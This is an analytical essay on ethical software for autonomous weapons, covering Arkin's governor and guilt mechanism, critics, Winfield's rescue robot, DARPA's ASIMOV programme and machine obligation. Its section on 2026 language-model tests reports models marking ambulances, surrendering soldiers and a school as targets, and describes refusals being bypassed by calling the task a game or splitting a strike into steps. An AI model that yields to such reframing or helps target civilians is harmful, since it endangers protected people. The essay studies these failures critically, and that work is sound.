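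In the convoy scenario, the governor must weigh harm as well as test prohibitions. The drone identifies a small enemy convoy with a hospital nearby to the west, a heavily populated apartment block to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack altogether, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The governor must still choose a weapon and a place to drop it.

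The governor limits collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, which people rate from 1 to 5 beforehand. At 1 it allows none, at 2 a low amount, at 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at 5 a high amount. The convoy is rated 2. The team also invented figures for the weapons. A Hellfire has a 20 percent chance of destroying a small convoy, endangers noncombatants within 20 feet and damages buildings within 10 feet. A GBU-12 has a 90 percent chance, endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet and damages buildings within 500 feet.

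The software starts with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, and tries different release positions. Some would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. Others would damage the apartment block, which is too much harm for a target with a rating of 2. It then finds a position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It counts that as low collateral damage, and the governor permits the attack.

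The published algorithm searches all the release positions for one weapon, keeps the least harmful, and moves on to a less powerful weapon only if that position is unacceptable. Since the bomb had an acceptable position, the search stopped there, without comparing the result with what a Hellfire would do.

The comparison would have been worth making. If each Hellfire had an independent 20 percent chance of success, firing all four would destroy the convoy about 59 percent of the time, and the people in the taxi would be safe unless the taxi was within 20 feet of an impact. A commander might still prefer the bomb, because its chance of success is 90 percent and a convoy that escapes may kill people later, but she would have had to weigh that against the danger to the people in the taxi.

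Arkin's team says the search follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce harm to civilians as well as avoid aiming at them. An algorithm that minimises harm only for the most powerful acceptable weapon falls short of that principle and is hard to reconcile with the legal duty to choose means that spare civilians where feasible. A programmer could easily make the software compare every weapon before choosing, but she would then have to specify how many percentage points of success to give up to save the life of someone in a taxi. The present version does not require her to make that decision.

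The bomb's two radii raise another problem. A family in a flat 600 feet from the impact would be outside the area where buildings would be damaged but well inside the area where noncombatants would be in danger. The team's account mentions possible deaths only in the taxi. Perhaps the apartment block stood more than 2,000 feet away, or the software treated people indoors as safe. The numbers are hypothetical, so we can't draw conclusions about real bombs from them, but a detail like this could determine whether the software counted only the taxi's passengers or also everyone in the building.

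### Simulated guilt

The governor relies on predictions, and Arkin's team expected some of them to be wrong, so they designed the ethical adaptor. After each attack, it compares the predicted collateral damage with the damage that the robot's sensors or people on the ground report. If the harm is worse than predicted, the adaptor adds to a running total. The team calls this total "guilt" but makes clear that the robot does not feel anything. The total can only rise during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

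Leaving out a term for criticism from human operators and a threshold that differs between robots, the amount added after an attack is:

guilt = a × (∞ × friendly casualties + 1 × noncombatant casualties + 50 × excess noncombatant casualties + 25 × excess damage to buildings)

"Excess" means beyond what the military necessity of the target allowed, and the software measures it in rough steps. The factor a is 1 for a mission of low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same mistake produces less guilt on a more important mission. A single friendly casualty immediately raises guilt to the maximum.

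In the team's example, a simulated helicopter on a mission of medium necessity bombs a target, with no civilian harm predicted. Troops nearby then report two dead noncombatants, and the robot's sensors detect serious damage to a civilian building. Each kind of excess counts as one step, so the guilt is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25), or 57.75. That exceeds the threshold for the most destructive weapons, so the adaptor switches off the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires and causes more noncombatant casualties than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off all remaining weapons. The helicopter can then do only unarmed work, such as reconnaissance, until people review the mission or override the adaptor.

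The two deaths contributed only 1.5 points, and the failure to predict the harm contributed the other 56.25. With the same weights, a robot that predicted every death correctly and stayed within its limits could kill 133 noncombatants before its guilt reached the maximum. Arkin and colleagues describe the weights as arbitrary, and no army would have to use them. Reacting strongly to surprises also makes some sense, because a surprise may mean that something is wrong with the robot or its information, but this makes the adaptor seem more like a fault detector than a conscience.

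*Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article, makes a similar complaint about the name. It compares the adaptor to a thermostat that cuts off the heating at a set temperature, and suggests that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral term than "guilt". The phrase "wishful mnemonics" comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned colleagues against naming parts of their programs after abilities they only hoped the programs would have. Arkin and colleagues also claim that a robot that strictly obeys the law of war exhibits compassion, because lawmakers have already written much compassion into the law. The article doubts that following programmed rules can make a robot compassionate, and adds that the law and the rules of engagement are far too vague to serve as instructions for a computer.

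The criticism is fair, and the names may well mislead people who never look at the formula. Arkin reports that in the 2007 survey, 49 percent of respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot and 59 percent thought the same of sympathy. Some of them surely meant more than a running total. Still, a robot that loses its weapons after unexpected deaths is better than one that keeps them, whatever the mechanism is called. A more serious limitation is that the adaptor does not protect the first people the robot kills by mistake. The team also planned, but had not built, a review after each mission that could turn the robot's mistakes into new prohibitions.

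### Accepting responsibility in advance

The responsibility advisor is a program for the soldier who sends the robot out. She logs in with her name, her military ID number and the date of her last training, and the advisor checks these against a central record. She picks a mission from a list that her commanders have approved. The advisor shows her a plain-language description of each obligation to fire, one at a time, with news stories about similar cases, and she ticks a box to confirm that she understands it. She does the same for any prohibition that has changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission.

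Arkin and colleagues also specify when people may overrule the governor. One operator can stop the robot from firing, immediately and without giving a reason. It takes two people, ideally the operator and her direct superior, to make the robot fire when the governor has blocked the shot. The advisor must first show the operator each prohibition she is about to break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. By overriding the governor, they turn the robot back into a remotely controlled weapon and take on full responsibility for the shot. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave this option out, so that operators cannot break the law in this way.

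To test the advisor, an experimenter pretended to be a new user and tried to start two missions. One was the cemetery scenario, and the other was based on video footage of an Apache helicopter attack on men planting a roadside bomb. In the footage, the crew killed two men and wounded a third, and the pilot was then instructed to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both cases.

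The Apache case supports coding rules into robots, because a robot with a working prohibition on shooting the wounded would have refused the instruction, provided it could detect from the air that the man was wounded. The test showed only that the advisor displays the text its programmers gave it. A tired soldier might tick the boxes without reading ten screens of obligations, as most people do with the terms of a software licence. Arkin and colleagues said that further experiments would examine whether people who use the advisor obey the law more often than people who do not.

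Even a soldier who reads every screen cannot foresee everything the robot will do. Her typed name records that she accepted responsibility, but it may still be unfair to blame her for a death that the screens gave her no reason to expect.

### What the simulations tested

All three programs ran in MissionLab, a simulator that Arkin's laboratory had developed. In both scenarios, the simulated drone had already identified its target with confidence before the governor had to act, so it did not have to recognise anything in blurred video. The team acknowledges that it invented the weapon effects, the levels of acceptable harm and the guilt weights.

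The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that the programs do what their designers intended. This evidence is useful because a design on paper often turns out to be impossible to build. But the governor blocked the attack on the cemetery because the programmers had written a rule about landmarks and listed the cemetery as one, so the test could have failed only if the code had contained a bug.

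The demonstrations did not test the original hypothesis that robots behave better than soldiers. Soldiers did not face the same scenarios, and the simulated drone faced only situations that its designers had thought of. Arkin correctly told the Army that the project had achieved all of its goals, which were to survey opinion and to design and build the software. But he thought it was too early to tell whether the larger venture would succeed. He said the remaining "daunting problems" included translating the law into a form that machines can use and telling combatants from noncombatants.

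A perfect governor could also have approved the strike on the school in Minab. If it had relied on the outdated targeting database, nothing would have triggered its prohibition on attacking schools. It could have helped only with a separate rule, such as a ban on attacking any site that nobody had checked for a year. Such a rule would be useful, but planners could apply it without a robot.

### Can a machine tell a civilian from a combatant?

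Arkin's team assumed that robots would one day recognise targets accurately, but critics think achieving this is most of the difficulty. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) gave his two most serious concerns: robots' inability to tell combatants from noncombatants, and proportionality. By 2012 he had expanded the first into three points.

Sharkey argued first that robots lacked adequate sensors and vision software. Their cameras and lasers might detect that something was a human being but little else, and British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. His second argument was that a computer can apply only what programmers can specify, and no definition of a civilian is precise enough to turn into code. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as a person who is not a combatant. Third, he argued that even a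 robot with perfect eyesight would lack the common sense to understand what people were doing. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies around until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The Harpy can distinguish a hostile radar signal from a friendly one, but it cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

Sharkey argues that the governor addresses none of this. He calls it a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has developed yet. He overstates slightly when he adds that it has no inference engine, because the prototype included a program that drew logical conclusions from its rules. But that program could not have told a funeral from a meeting of insurgents unless another system had already labelled the scene.

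Arkin and colleagues concede that accurate target recognition is beyond the state of the art in most situations. They still believe that robots can eventually outperform people at it, because robots will have more kinds of sensors, faster computers and data from many more vantage points. A robot that remains uncertain can also hold fire and look again, which a frightened soldier may not be able to do. In effect, Arkin argues that a robot only has to make fewer wrongful attacks than a soldier would, and that soldiers make many.

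The part about holding fire answers Sharkey better than the part about sensors, and it also weakens his point about definitions. A robot does not need a definition of a civilian if it treats everyone as a civilian until it has strong evidence that they are a combatant, which is roughly what the law requires of soldiers in cases of doubt. This would work tolerably well against tanks or troops in uniform. At a checkpoint in Iraq, where a bomber dressed and drove like everyone else, a robot with this rule would either almost never fire or have to judge people by their behaviour, which would take the common sense that Sharkey says robots lack.

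Some of Sharkey's technical claims now look too pessimistic. He expected only limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years, though he did not exclude a breakthrough. Software can now often pick out a rifle or a pair of raised hands in a clear picture, and language models can do some common-sense reasoning about situations described to them. But a battlefield seldom provides a clear picture, and an enemy has every reason to obscure it. A man with a rifle may also be a farmer guarding his sheep. Better cameras may reduce this uncertainty but will not remove it, because no sensor detects intention directly.

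Sharkey's objection about proportionality depends less on progress in sensors. He says the easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least collateral damage once somebody has decided to attack. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat", and the governor does the same kind of job when it searches for a release position. The hard problem, he says, is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any civilian deaths at all.

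People give the governor a table of acceptable harm and a rating from 1 to 5 in advance, and it uses these to handle the hard problem. This is less objectionable than leaving the judgement to the robot, but the person who rates a convoy as a 2 makes that judgement before anyone knows a taxi will be beside it.

The disagreement between Arkin and Sharkey matters more for some uses of the robot than for others. In submarine warfare, or in an attack on air defences, there may be few or no civilian objects to confuse with military ones, so a robot might be able to make the distinction with quite simple sensors. *Robots and Respect* argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in such settings is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, but maintains that such targeting is still ethically problematic in some way. Arkin's hypothesis was more ambitious, because the misconduct that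 worried him in Iraq took place among civilians, in houses and on roads.

Opponents who argue only from distinction also take a risk, because better technology could prove them wrong. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sharkey helped to found, does not rely on that argument. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* declares that at least one human being must be personally responsible for any decision to use violent force, and it does not claim that law, philosophy or science can prove this. That principle would count against an autonomous weapon even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

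## Later experiments with machines that apply ethical rules

Arkin's team demonstrated the ethical governor only in simulation, with targets that the software had already identified. Since then, researchers have tried ethical rules on physical robots and tested language models on targeting tasks. They have learned a fair amount about how such software fails, but their tests do not yet show that a machine would fight more lawfully than soldiers.

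### A robot that keeps others out of a hole

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A had to cross an arena without falling into a hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot H stood in for a person heading straight for the hole without noticing it.

Every half second, a program called a consequence engine simulated about 30 actions robot A could take next and predicted what would happen to both robots over the following ten seconds. In the team's worked example, the program rates danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If A stands still, its own danger is 0 but the person's is 10, because she falls in. If A moves into her path, the two may collide, which rates 4 for each of them. The rule is that A protects itself if all its options are equally safe for the person, and otherwise picks the option least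 dangerous for her, so in this case it risks the collision.

Winfield's rule makes the robot change course to prevent harm that it did not cause. Arkin's governor cannot do this, because it only blocks harmful actions that another program proposes. Winfield's rule is closer to what most people mean by an ethical obligation than the robot's duty to fire on convoys in Arkin's work.

In the first of the team's three trials, A was alone in the arena and avoided the hole every time. In the second, the team added H, and A kept it out of the hole in every run by intercepting it, which made H turn away to avoid a collision. In the third, two robots approached the hole from the same distance. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account, reports that A saved one robot in 16 of 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

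There was time to save at least one, but A sometimes set off towards one robot, turned towards the other and reached neither. Winfield (2025) explains that this "dithering" occurred because A could change its decision every half second. If A had picked a robot at random and stuck with it, it would have saved at least 33 of the 66 robots instead of 22. Winfield deliberately left out any rule for choosing, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. It is reasonable to leave the choice of whom to save to ethicists, but their expertise isn't needed to decide that A should save one robot rather than none.

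The experiment was simpler than a real rescue. An overhead tracking system told A where everything was, and the consequence engine ran on a laptop. H was easy to predict because it drove straight ahead unless something got in its way. Drivers at a checkpoint are less predictable, and a bomber would try to act unpredictably. Winfield and colleagues claimed only a proof of principle, and did not suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

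Vanderelst and Winfield later showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) that the same kind of mechanism could also serve harmful ends. They concluded that preventing such misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires governance backed by legislation.

Arkin's later work moved away from weapons. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his team had adapted the governor for a robot that sits with a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, which makes it harder for the caregiver to read the patient's feelings and can damage their relationship. The robot intervenes if, for example, one of them starts yelling, and its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the law of war. In 2017 the team was testing it on volunteers aged 50 or over who did not have the disease. Arkin said that the hard part was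 recognising when someone's dignity was at stake. Sharkey had raised a similar problem, with higher stakes, about recognising civilians.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

In January 2024, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, took up the problem of testing. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited companies and universities to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or write software for them. Its name refers to Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose stories explore how simple laws for robots go wrong.

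Each contractor breaks down the Pentagon's five principles for AI, that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, into things a tester can measure. The contractor also builds a simulator that generates scenes as cameras, heat sensors, lasers and radar would record them. At the checkpoint, the simulator might begin with a lorry full of uniformed soldiers on an empty road, then add a bus, then put the soldiers in ordinary clothes. The tester runs a weapon's software through all the versions and scores both the difficulty of each scene and the software's decisions. DARPA suggested reporting the scores as readiness levels, like the scale engineers already use to describe how close a technology is to practical use.

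DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). UNSW is working with Arizona State University, according to UNSW (2025). CoVar's method uses knowledge graphs, or networks of linked facts, to represent the scene and what the commander wants. Robo Daily's *CoVar to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems under DARPA ASIMOV contract*, a reposted company announcement, says that the graphs will produce an "ethical challenge rating" for each scenario and calls the approach a "mathematics of ethics". However, the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

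His doubt seems justified, because the main measures DARPA planned to use to judge the benchmarks do not test whether a score is right. Coverage is the share of scenarios and weapon software that a benchmark can evaluate. Repeatability is based on how much the score changes when the scenario changes slightly. Compactness, which DARPA planned to measure in the second phase, is how few dimensions the benchmark can use while keeping 90 percent of its earlier coverage. A benchmark could do well on all three and still give a high score to software that shoots people in taxis. To guard against this, a separate group of advisers on ethics, law and society reviews the results from a human point of view. The programme therefore still depends on people's moral judgement, though it may make that judgement easier to apply consistently.

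DARPA also describes following the commander's intent as a key part of the programme. A benchmark that gives credit for this would need some cases in which the commander intends something unlawful. Otherwise, a high score might only show that the software follows orders.

ASIMOV also leaves out much of the problem of recognition. DARPA wants to measure how a weapon reasons about a scene, not how well it detects and classifies objects, and it accepts that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors record. Testing reasoning separately from recognition helps a tester see which has failed. But the Tornado's crew died because of a wrong classification, and a weapon that reasons very well could make the same mistake.

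The two phases last 24 months in total, so a full run would end around the end of 2026. DARPA's descriptions of the programme give aims and methods but no scores for any weapon. *REBAR*, a DARPA-funded paper that appeared in May 2026, is short for "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness", which closely matches ASIMOV's vocabulary. A published benchmark would let outsiders check which decisions earn a good score, which matters more at this stage than any one weapon's result.

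### Language models and the law of war

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the US military has adopted language models far faster than testers can evaluate them, and that the tests should reflect the conditions in which people use the models.

The most detailed recent test comes from Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. In 2026, Vals researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-6, Gemini 4, Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian report on the study, says they built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine and produced nearly 200 drone-camera views of it. They also used real drone footage and real satellite images of Minab.

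UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers asked the models to mark possible targets or to say whether people were visible, because the models usually refused to decide on strikes. In the drone scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of trials and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79 percent. Some models repeatedly marked ambulances, medics treating the wounded, and soldiers who had put down their weapons and raised their hands. The law of war clearly protects all of these.

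The satellite images of Minab dated from 2024 and 2025, years after a wall had separated the school from the military compound. In ordinary trials, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 cases and OpenAI's models never did, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. When the researchers presented the task as a video game, the three OpenAI models marked the school in 28, 41 and 34 percent of trials, and Claude did so in 23 of 32.

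This suggests that the OpenAI models did better at first partly because they refused more often, not because they could recognise a school. The drone scenes also support this, since GPT-6 Astra cooperated in 6 percent of trials at first but in 92 percent once the researchers called the task a game. Refusing is the right response for a product that anyone can buy, but a model that refuses everything has not shown that it can apply the principle of distinction.

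In another simulated scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify two small children and four adults, who were either civilians or surrendering soldiers, and explosives then hit them. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* quotes the model's response afterwards: "I won't keep doing that, and I'm troubled that I didn't stop sooner." Like Arkin's simulated guilt, this came too late for the first victims. The scenario also shows how someone can get around a rule by dividing an attack into steps. A flood rescue team might also ask whether there are people in a picture, so the question doesn't reveal that a bomb will follow the answer.

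Anthropic told NDTV that the examples clearly broke its rules. It said the test assessed image recognition, not performance in real military operations, and that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its rules also prohibit such uses. Both said they were developing more safeguards, which seems necessary because the companies' external filters had not blocked any requests.

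The study did not measure the error rate of any weapon. Vals tested commercial models, not versions that companies might supply to a military, and such models are still too slow to guide a drone in flight. The 32 trials on the school all repeated one case, so they are little evidence of how often a model would misidentify other schools. Vals considers it a more immediate risk that people will use the models to label large amounts of combat video and then train targeting software on the labels. That software could be fast enough for a drone, and it would learn the models' mistakes.

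*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses a simulated conflict in which language models act for nations over several turns. It examines whether the models keep to the legal rules on targets and how much civilian harm they tolerate. The simulation is less like interpreting sensor data and more like the work of a headquarters, where one bad decision can make the next seem more acceptable. It could reveal a model that becomes less cautious as a war goes on, which tests on separate pictures could not.

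### Whether ethics can be computed

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks much of this work starts from a mistake. In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), she argues that the ethics of killing cannot be reduced to computation.

Part of her argument is that anyone calculating whether an attack is right has to divide the situation into variables and give each one a weight. The weights reflect that person's own priorities, but the result looks objective. Arkin's formula for guilt, for example, counted unexpected damage to a building 25 times as heavily as a predicted death. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a way for an autonomous weapon to derive such weights itself by simulating many scenarios with different levels of proportionality and protection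 for its own side. People would then choose the method that produces the weights instead of choosing the weights themselves.

Schwarz also objects that moral reasoning about autonomous weapons tends to leave out the people being killed. She cites the philosopher Eric Riesen, who argues that armies should use these weapons because they spare soldiers physical danger, psychological harm and the moral burden of killing. Cappuccio and colleagues argue similarly that armies should replace soldiers with machines because armies ought to minimise the trauma of killing, which only beings with a conscience can suffer. Schwarz thinks these arguments treat killing as a problem mainly because it harms the killer.

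Her deepest objection is that morality grows out of relations between people who know they can hurt one another and who depend on one another's trust, and is not simply a system of rules. AI software finds statistical patterns in data and does not understand these relations, so in her view adding better rules will not make it ethical.

The engineers reply that an incomplete check can still be useful. A program that blocks an attack on a listed hospital prevents a war crime even if it doesn't understand what a hospital is for. Arkin told Weng that capturing all of human morality or all of the laws of war is impossible. His team coded only the rules that matter in a narrow situation, such as clearing a building, where the software must not shoot a civilian or someone who has surrendered. The team never intended to field the prototype.

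This answers the claim that rules are useless without understanding, but Schwarz can accept it and still object to how armies use the program. A program that can only stop a soldier from firing makes an unlawful attack less likely if she was going to fire anyway. But if an army removes her because it has the program, the program has to catch everything she would have caught. Even if she stays, the program might make her less careful, as the Patriot crews' trust in their computer suggests.

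In his reply, Arkin also concedes a good deal, since he wants armies to use such systems only in high-intensity wars between states, not in modern counter-insurgency. That limit is prudent, but it excludes most of the war in Iraq. Clearing buildings is also a strange example of a narrow problem, because families may be inside.

Schwarz's criticism of Riesen and Cappuccio seems right, but it applies less to Arkin, whose stated aim was to protect civilians. Researchers could test whether his kind of software would protect them by comparing how many unlawful attacks it stops with how many it makes possible.

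### What a convincing test would need

Neither Winfield's robot nor Arkin's simulated drone was tested with realistic sensing. A convincing test would have to give the software raw data from the sensors it would use, with dust, darkness, damaged equipment and people trying to fool it. Some of the maps and databases should also be out of date, as they were before the Minab strike.

The test cases should include ones that military lawyers dispute. A case involving a school full of children tests whether the software makes gross errors, but proportionality is harder to judge in cases such as the taxi beside the convoy. Testers could give each case to a panel of lawyers and commanders before running the software. Where the panel agreed, they could score the software's answer as right or wrong. Where the panel disagreed, they could check whether the software stopped and referred the case to a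 person. They would also have to count the lawful targets that the software missed, because otherwise a machine that never fired would get the best score.

Because Arkin's claim compares robots with people, soldiers would need to face the same cases as the software, with the same information and time. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes a US Military Academy program that puts cadets in charge of simulated autonomous weapons and scores their decisions on ethics. Testers could adapt its scenarios so that cadets and weapon software each decide whether to fire. But cadets in a classroom are calmer than soldiers in their ninth month in Iraq, so the test should also include tired, experienced troops, and some who have had the ethics training that seemed to improve conduct there. It should also test soldiers working with the software, since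 a soldier who trusts it may catch fewer errors than she would alone.

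## Whether a machine can have an ethical obligation

If a robot passed the kind of test just described and made fewer unlawful attacks than tired soldiers with the same information, that would be good evidence that its behaviour conforms to the law of war. It would not show that the law binds the robot, or that anyone could rightly blame it for a mistake. Roboticists began discussing those questions with philosophers and lawyers in 2004.

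### What roboethics said about weapons

In January of that year, Gianmarco Veruggio's organisation, Scuola di Robotica, held the first symposium on roboethics in Sanremo with an engineering laboratory from Pisa and a theological institute from Rome. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) reports that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui noticed three attitudes among the participants. Some thought their work was strictly technical and carried no moral responsibility. Others wanted robots to respect social conventions, and a few worried about long-term effects such as the gap between rich and poor countries. Veruggio also mentions "intelligent" weapons that kill people, and lists responsibility for what robots do as a legal issue still to be debated.

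*EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) came out in July 2006, after a workshop in Genoa early that year that a European research network paid for. More than 50 specialists contributed to it, and about one of its 42 pages covers military robots. Veruggio expects autonomous tanks, intelligent missiles and humanoid robot soldiers. The benefits he lists include fewer deaths in the army that owns the robots and unemotional behaviour that is "potentially more ethical than humans", a hypothesis that Ronald Arkin was about to investigate for the US Army. Arkin sat on an engineering committee on roboethics that held a workshop in 2005, which may explain the resemblance. The problems include robots that cannot cope with complicated hostile surroundings, machines that become unpredictable as they learn, and the "assignment of liability for misbehaviours or crimes". Veruggio recommends public debate,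 critical thinking among scientists who work on military projects, and working groups on compliance with international rules, but not a ban.

The roadmap deals with the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and places responsibility on them, but it leaves open how to divide liability among them. Veruggio set aside the ethics of the robots themselves because he was looking only ten years ahead and thought it premature to discuss machines with consciousness or free will. He did not argue that no machine could ever have a duty.

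Veruggio later took a firmer position. In a joint interview, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, Veruggio and Operto (2010) reject the idea that roboethics is an "ethical chip" in the hardware. Veruggio says that only human beings can bear moral responsibility, because they have reason and free will, and that in civilised societies only people may decide the fate of other people. He thinks that giving a robot a "license to kill" is too grave a step for any nation to take alone. Yet he also repeats a European research project's recommendation that people need not approve every action of every robot beforehand. The two views are compatible if weapons are an exception to a rule about robots in general, though he does not say so. Dabringer published the interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, a collection that also includes interviews with Arkin and Noel Sharkey.

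### The Navy's report on programming morality

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study paid for by the US Navy and written for its Office of Naval Research, looks more closely at the machine. Much of its discussion of software comes from the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

Lin and colleagues call a robot "operationally moral" if its designers can foresee every choice it will face and program a suitable response. An example is a checkpoint gun with steel stops that prevent it from turning towards a school. The gun does not need to know what a school is, and the people who built and placed it entirely determine its behaviour. A robot has "functional morality" if it can itself assess moral considerations and respond to them, for instance by holding fire when a driver raises his hands. Lin and colleagues think armies will need such robots, because designers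 cannot anticipate everything an autonomous machine will meet on a battlefield. But functional morality is still only a more flexible way of conforming to moral standards. A robot could respond correctly to raised hands even if no rule bound it and nobody could blame it for failing.

Engineers could program functional morality from the top down, by choosing an ethical theory and turning it into algorithms. The theory might be a list of duties or utilitarianism, which requires an agent to choose the action with the best overall consequences. Utilitarianism is hard to compute because a programmer must decide how far ahead the robot should predict and whose welfare it should count. A robot that tried to calculate the consequences thoroughly might not finish before the car reached the barrier.

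Lists of duties have other problems, which Lin and colleagues illustrate with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. A robot could still serve someone water it did not know was contaminated. If the law covered only known harm, a criminal could divide a murder among several robots, with one placing the dynamite, another attaching the cord and a third lighting it. The clause about inaction might keep a robot so busy preventing small risks that it never did its job. Without that clause, the robot could begin an automatic firing sequence and then let a noncombatant wander into the line of fire. The law is also useless for an armed robot, since the army wants the robot to injure people.

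Even with rewritten laws, duties could conflict, and the robot would still have to recognise when each one applies. For example, a robot that protects the wounded has to understand that a medic holding a knife over a soldier is trying to save him. Lin and colleagues find it plausible that no finite set of rules can guarantee ethical behaviour when many actions are possible.

Engineers could instead work from the bottom up, by putting software through many situations and rewarding good behaviour until it develops the right habits, somewhat as a child does. But they would still have to define good behaviour precisely enough to reward it, which brings back much of the original problem. The learned habits may also fail in a new situation, and a neural network does not produce an explanation of why it fired a weapon.

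Lin and colleagues prefer a hybrid, in which programmers fix some rules and the robot learns how to act well within them. They compare the result to a virtuous character suited to a particular job. The army needs a robot that can tell enemies from allies and is fierce to enemies and helpful to allies, so a generally kind character would be unsuitable. For the foreseeable future, they suggest using the law of war and the rules of engagement as a "proxy" for a full morality, and sending the robot only into situations its limited character can handle.

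Lin and colleagues reject a simple list of laws, but they make another list the fixed part of their robot. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because the law of war already exists, so programmers do not have to settle which moral theory is true, and because Lin and colleagues want the robot to do better than soldiers, not to be perfect. But a robot would find the medic with the knife as hard to recognise under the Geneva Conventions as under Asimov's laws. Their later claim that a properly programmed robot "can ensure it will not violate" the law of war is therefore much too strong, and their own doubts about finite rules count against it.

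### Robots as legal quasi-agents

Lin and colleagues also ask what a court could do with a robot that killed unlawfully. For now, they would treat it as a product, like a toaster or a car. As robots become more capable, Lin and colleagues expect courts to treat some of them as "quasi-agents", with a few of the rights and duties of a person.

Courts already do this for children. A minor usually cannot sign a binding contract, but killing a minor is murder. Lin and colleagues also mention athletes' agents, whose signatures bind their clients. On that model, a robot would exercise its owner's legal powers at a distance, and whoever gave it permission to act would be responsible. The comparison works for the owner but is weaker for the robot, because an athlete's agent has legal duties of her own and her client can sue her for misconduct.

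Corporations are a better precedent for a duty without a human mind. They can own property, and courts can convict them of crimes. A fine is an effective punishment because a corporation exists to make money. Lin and colleagues find no equivalent for robots, which have no single purpose that a court could frustrate to punish them. Traditional punishment is supposed to have wrongdoers make amends to society, reform them or deter others. Taking a robot apart would do none of these, although it would stop that robot from killing again, as putting down a dangerous dog does. Lin and colleagues leave open whether engineers might one day build a robot that a court could punish.

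A legislature could already make robots quasi-agents by passing a statute that gave them duties. The robots would then have legal obligations in a thin sense, perhaps backed by compulsory insurance. Whether they had ethical obligations would depend on what they were like, which a statute cannot change.

### The argument that machines cannot have obligations

Most people who deny that a robot can have ethical obligations rely on some version of this argument:

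1. A being has ethical obligations only if it can understand them, can choose freely whether to meet them, and can deserve blame or punishment for failing.
2. The robots that armies have, or could soon build, can do none of these things.
3. Therefore these robots have no ethical obligations.

Arkin's ethical governor, which checks each proposed attack against coded rules, shows why the claim about understanding is plausible. It can match the label "medical facility" to a prohibition, but it does not understand that people go there when they are ill. Language models are a harder case because they can explain what hospitals are for and why nobody should bomb them. They can also produce statements of remorse, as Claude did in the targeting tests of 2026. But a model can learn from human writing what remorseful people say, so these statements are weak evidence that it understands the failure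 as its own. Philosophers disagree about what would count as stronger evidence.

Free choice is harder to assess, because it is unclear how much freedom people have. If a free decision must have no prior cause, soldiers may not be free either. Many philosophers instead count a person as free if she can recognise reasons and act on them, and a sufficiently advanced machine might do that. Lin and colleagues, following Immanuel Kant, require the ability to choose one's own goals. A military robot could choose among ways of reaching a target, and even learn better ones, but people would have chosen its goals. They call this "slave morality". Unlike a human slave, who can refuse an order and face terrible consequences, a properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake. They conclude that the robot is a tool that nobody can blame, and that the commander is normally responsible for it.

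The part of the argument about blame is its strongest when applied to present machines but its weakest as a general theory. It assumes that a being that can never deserve blame can never have a duty. People can have duties on occasions when they deserve no blame, as the driver with the broken speedometer does. But that driver could deserve blame on another day, and it is hard to find a convincing example of a being that has duties but could never deserve blame for anything.

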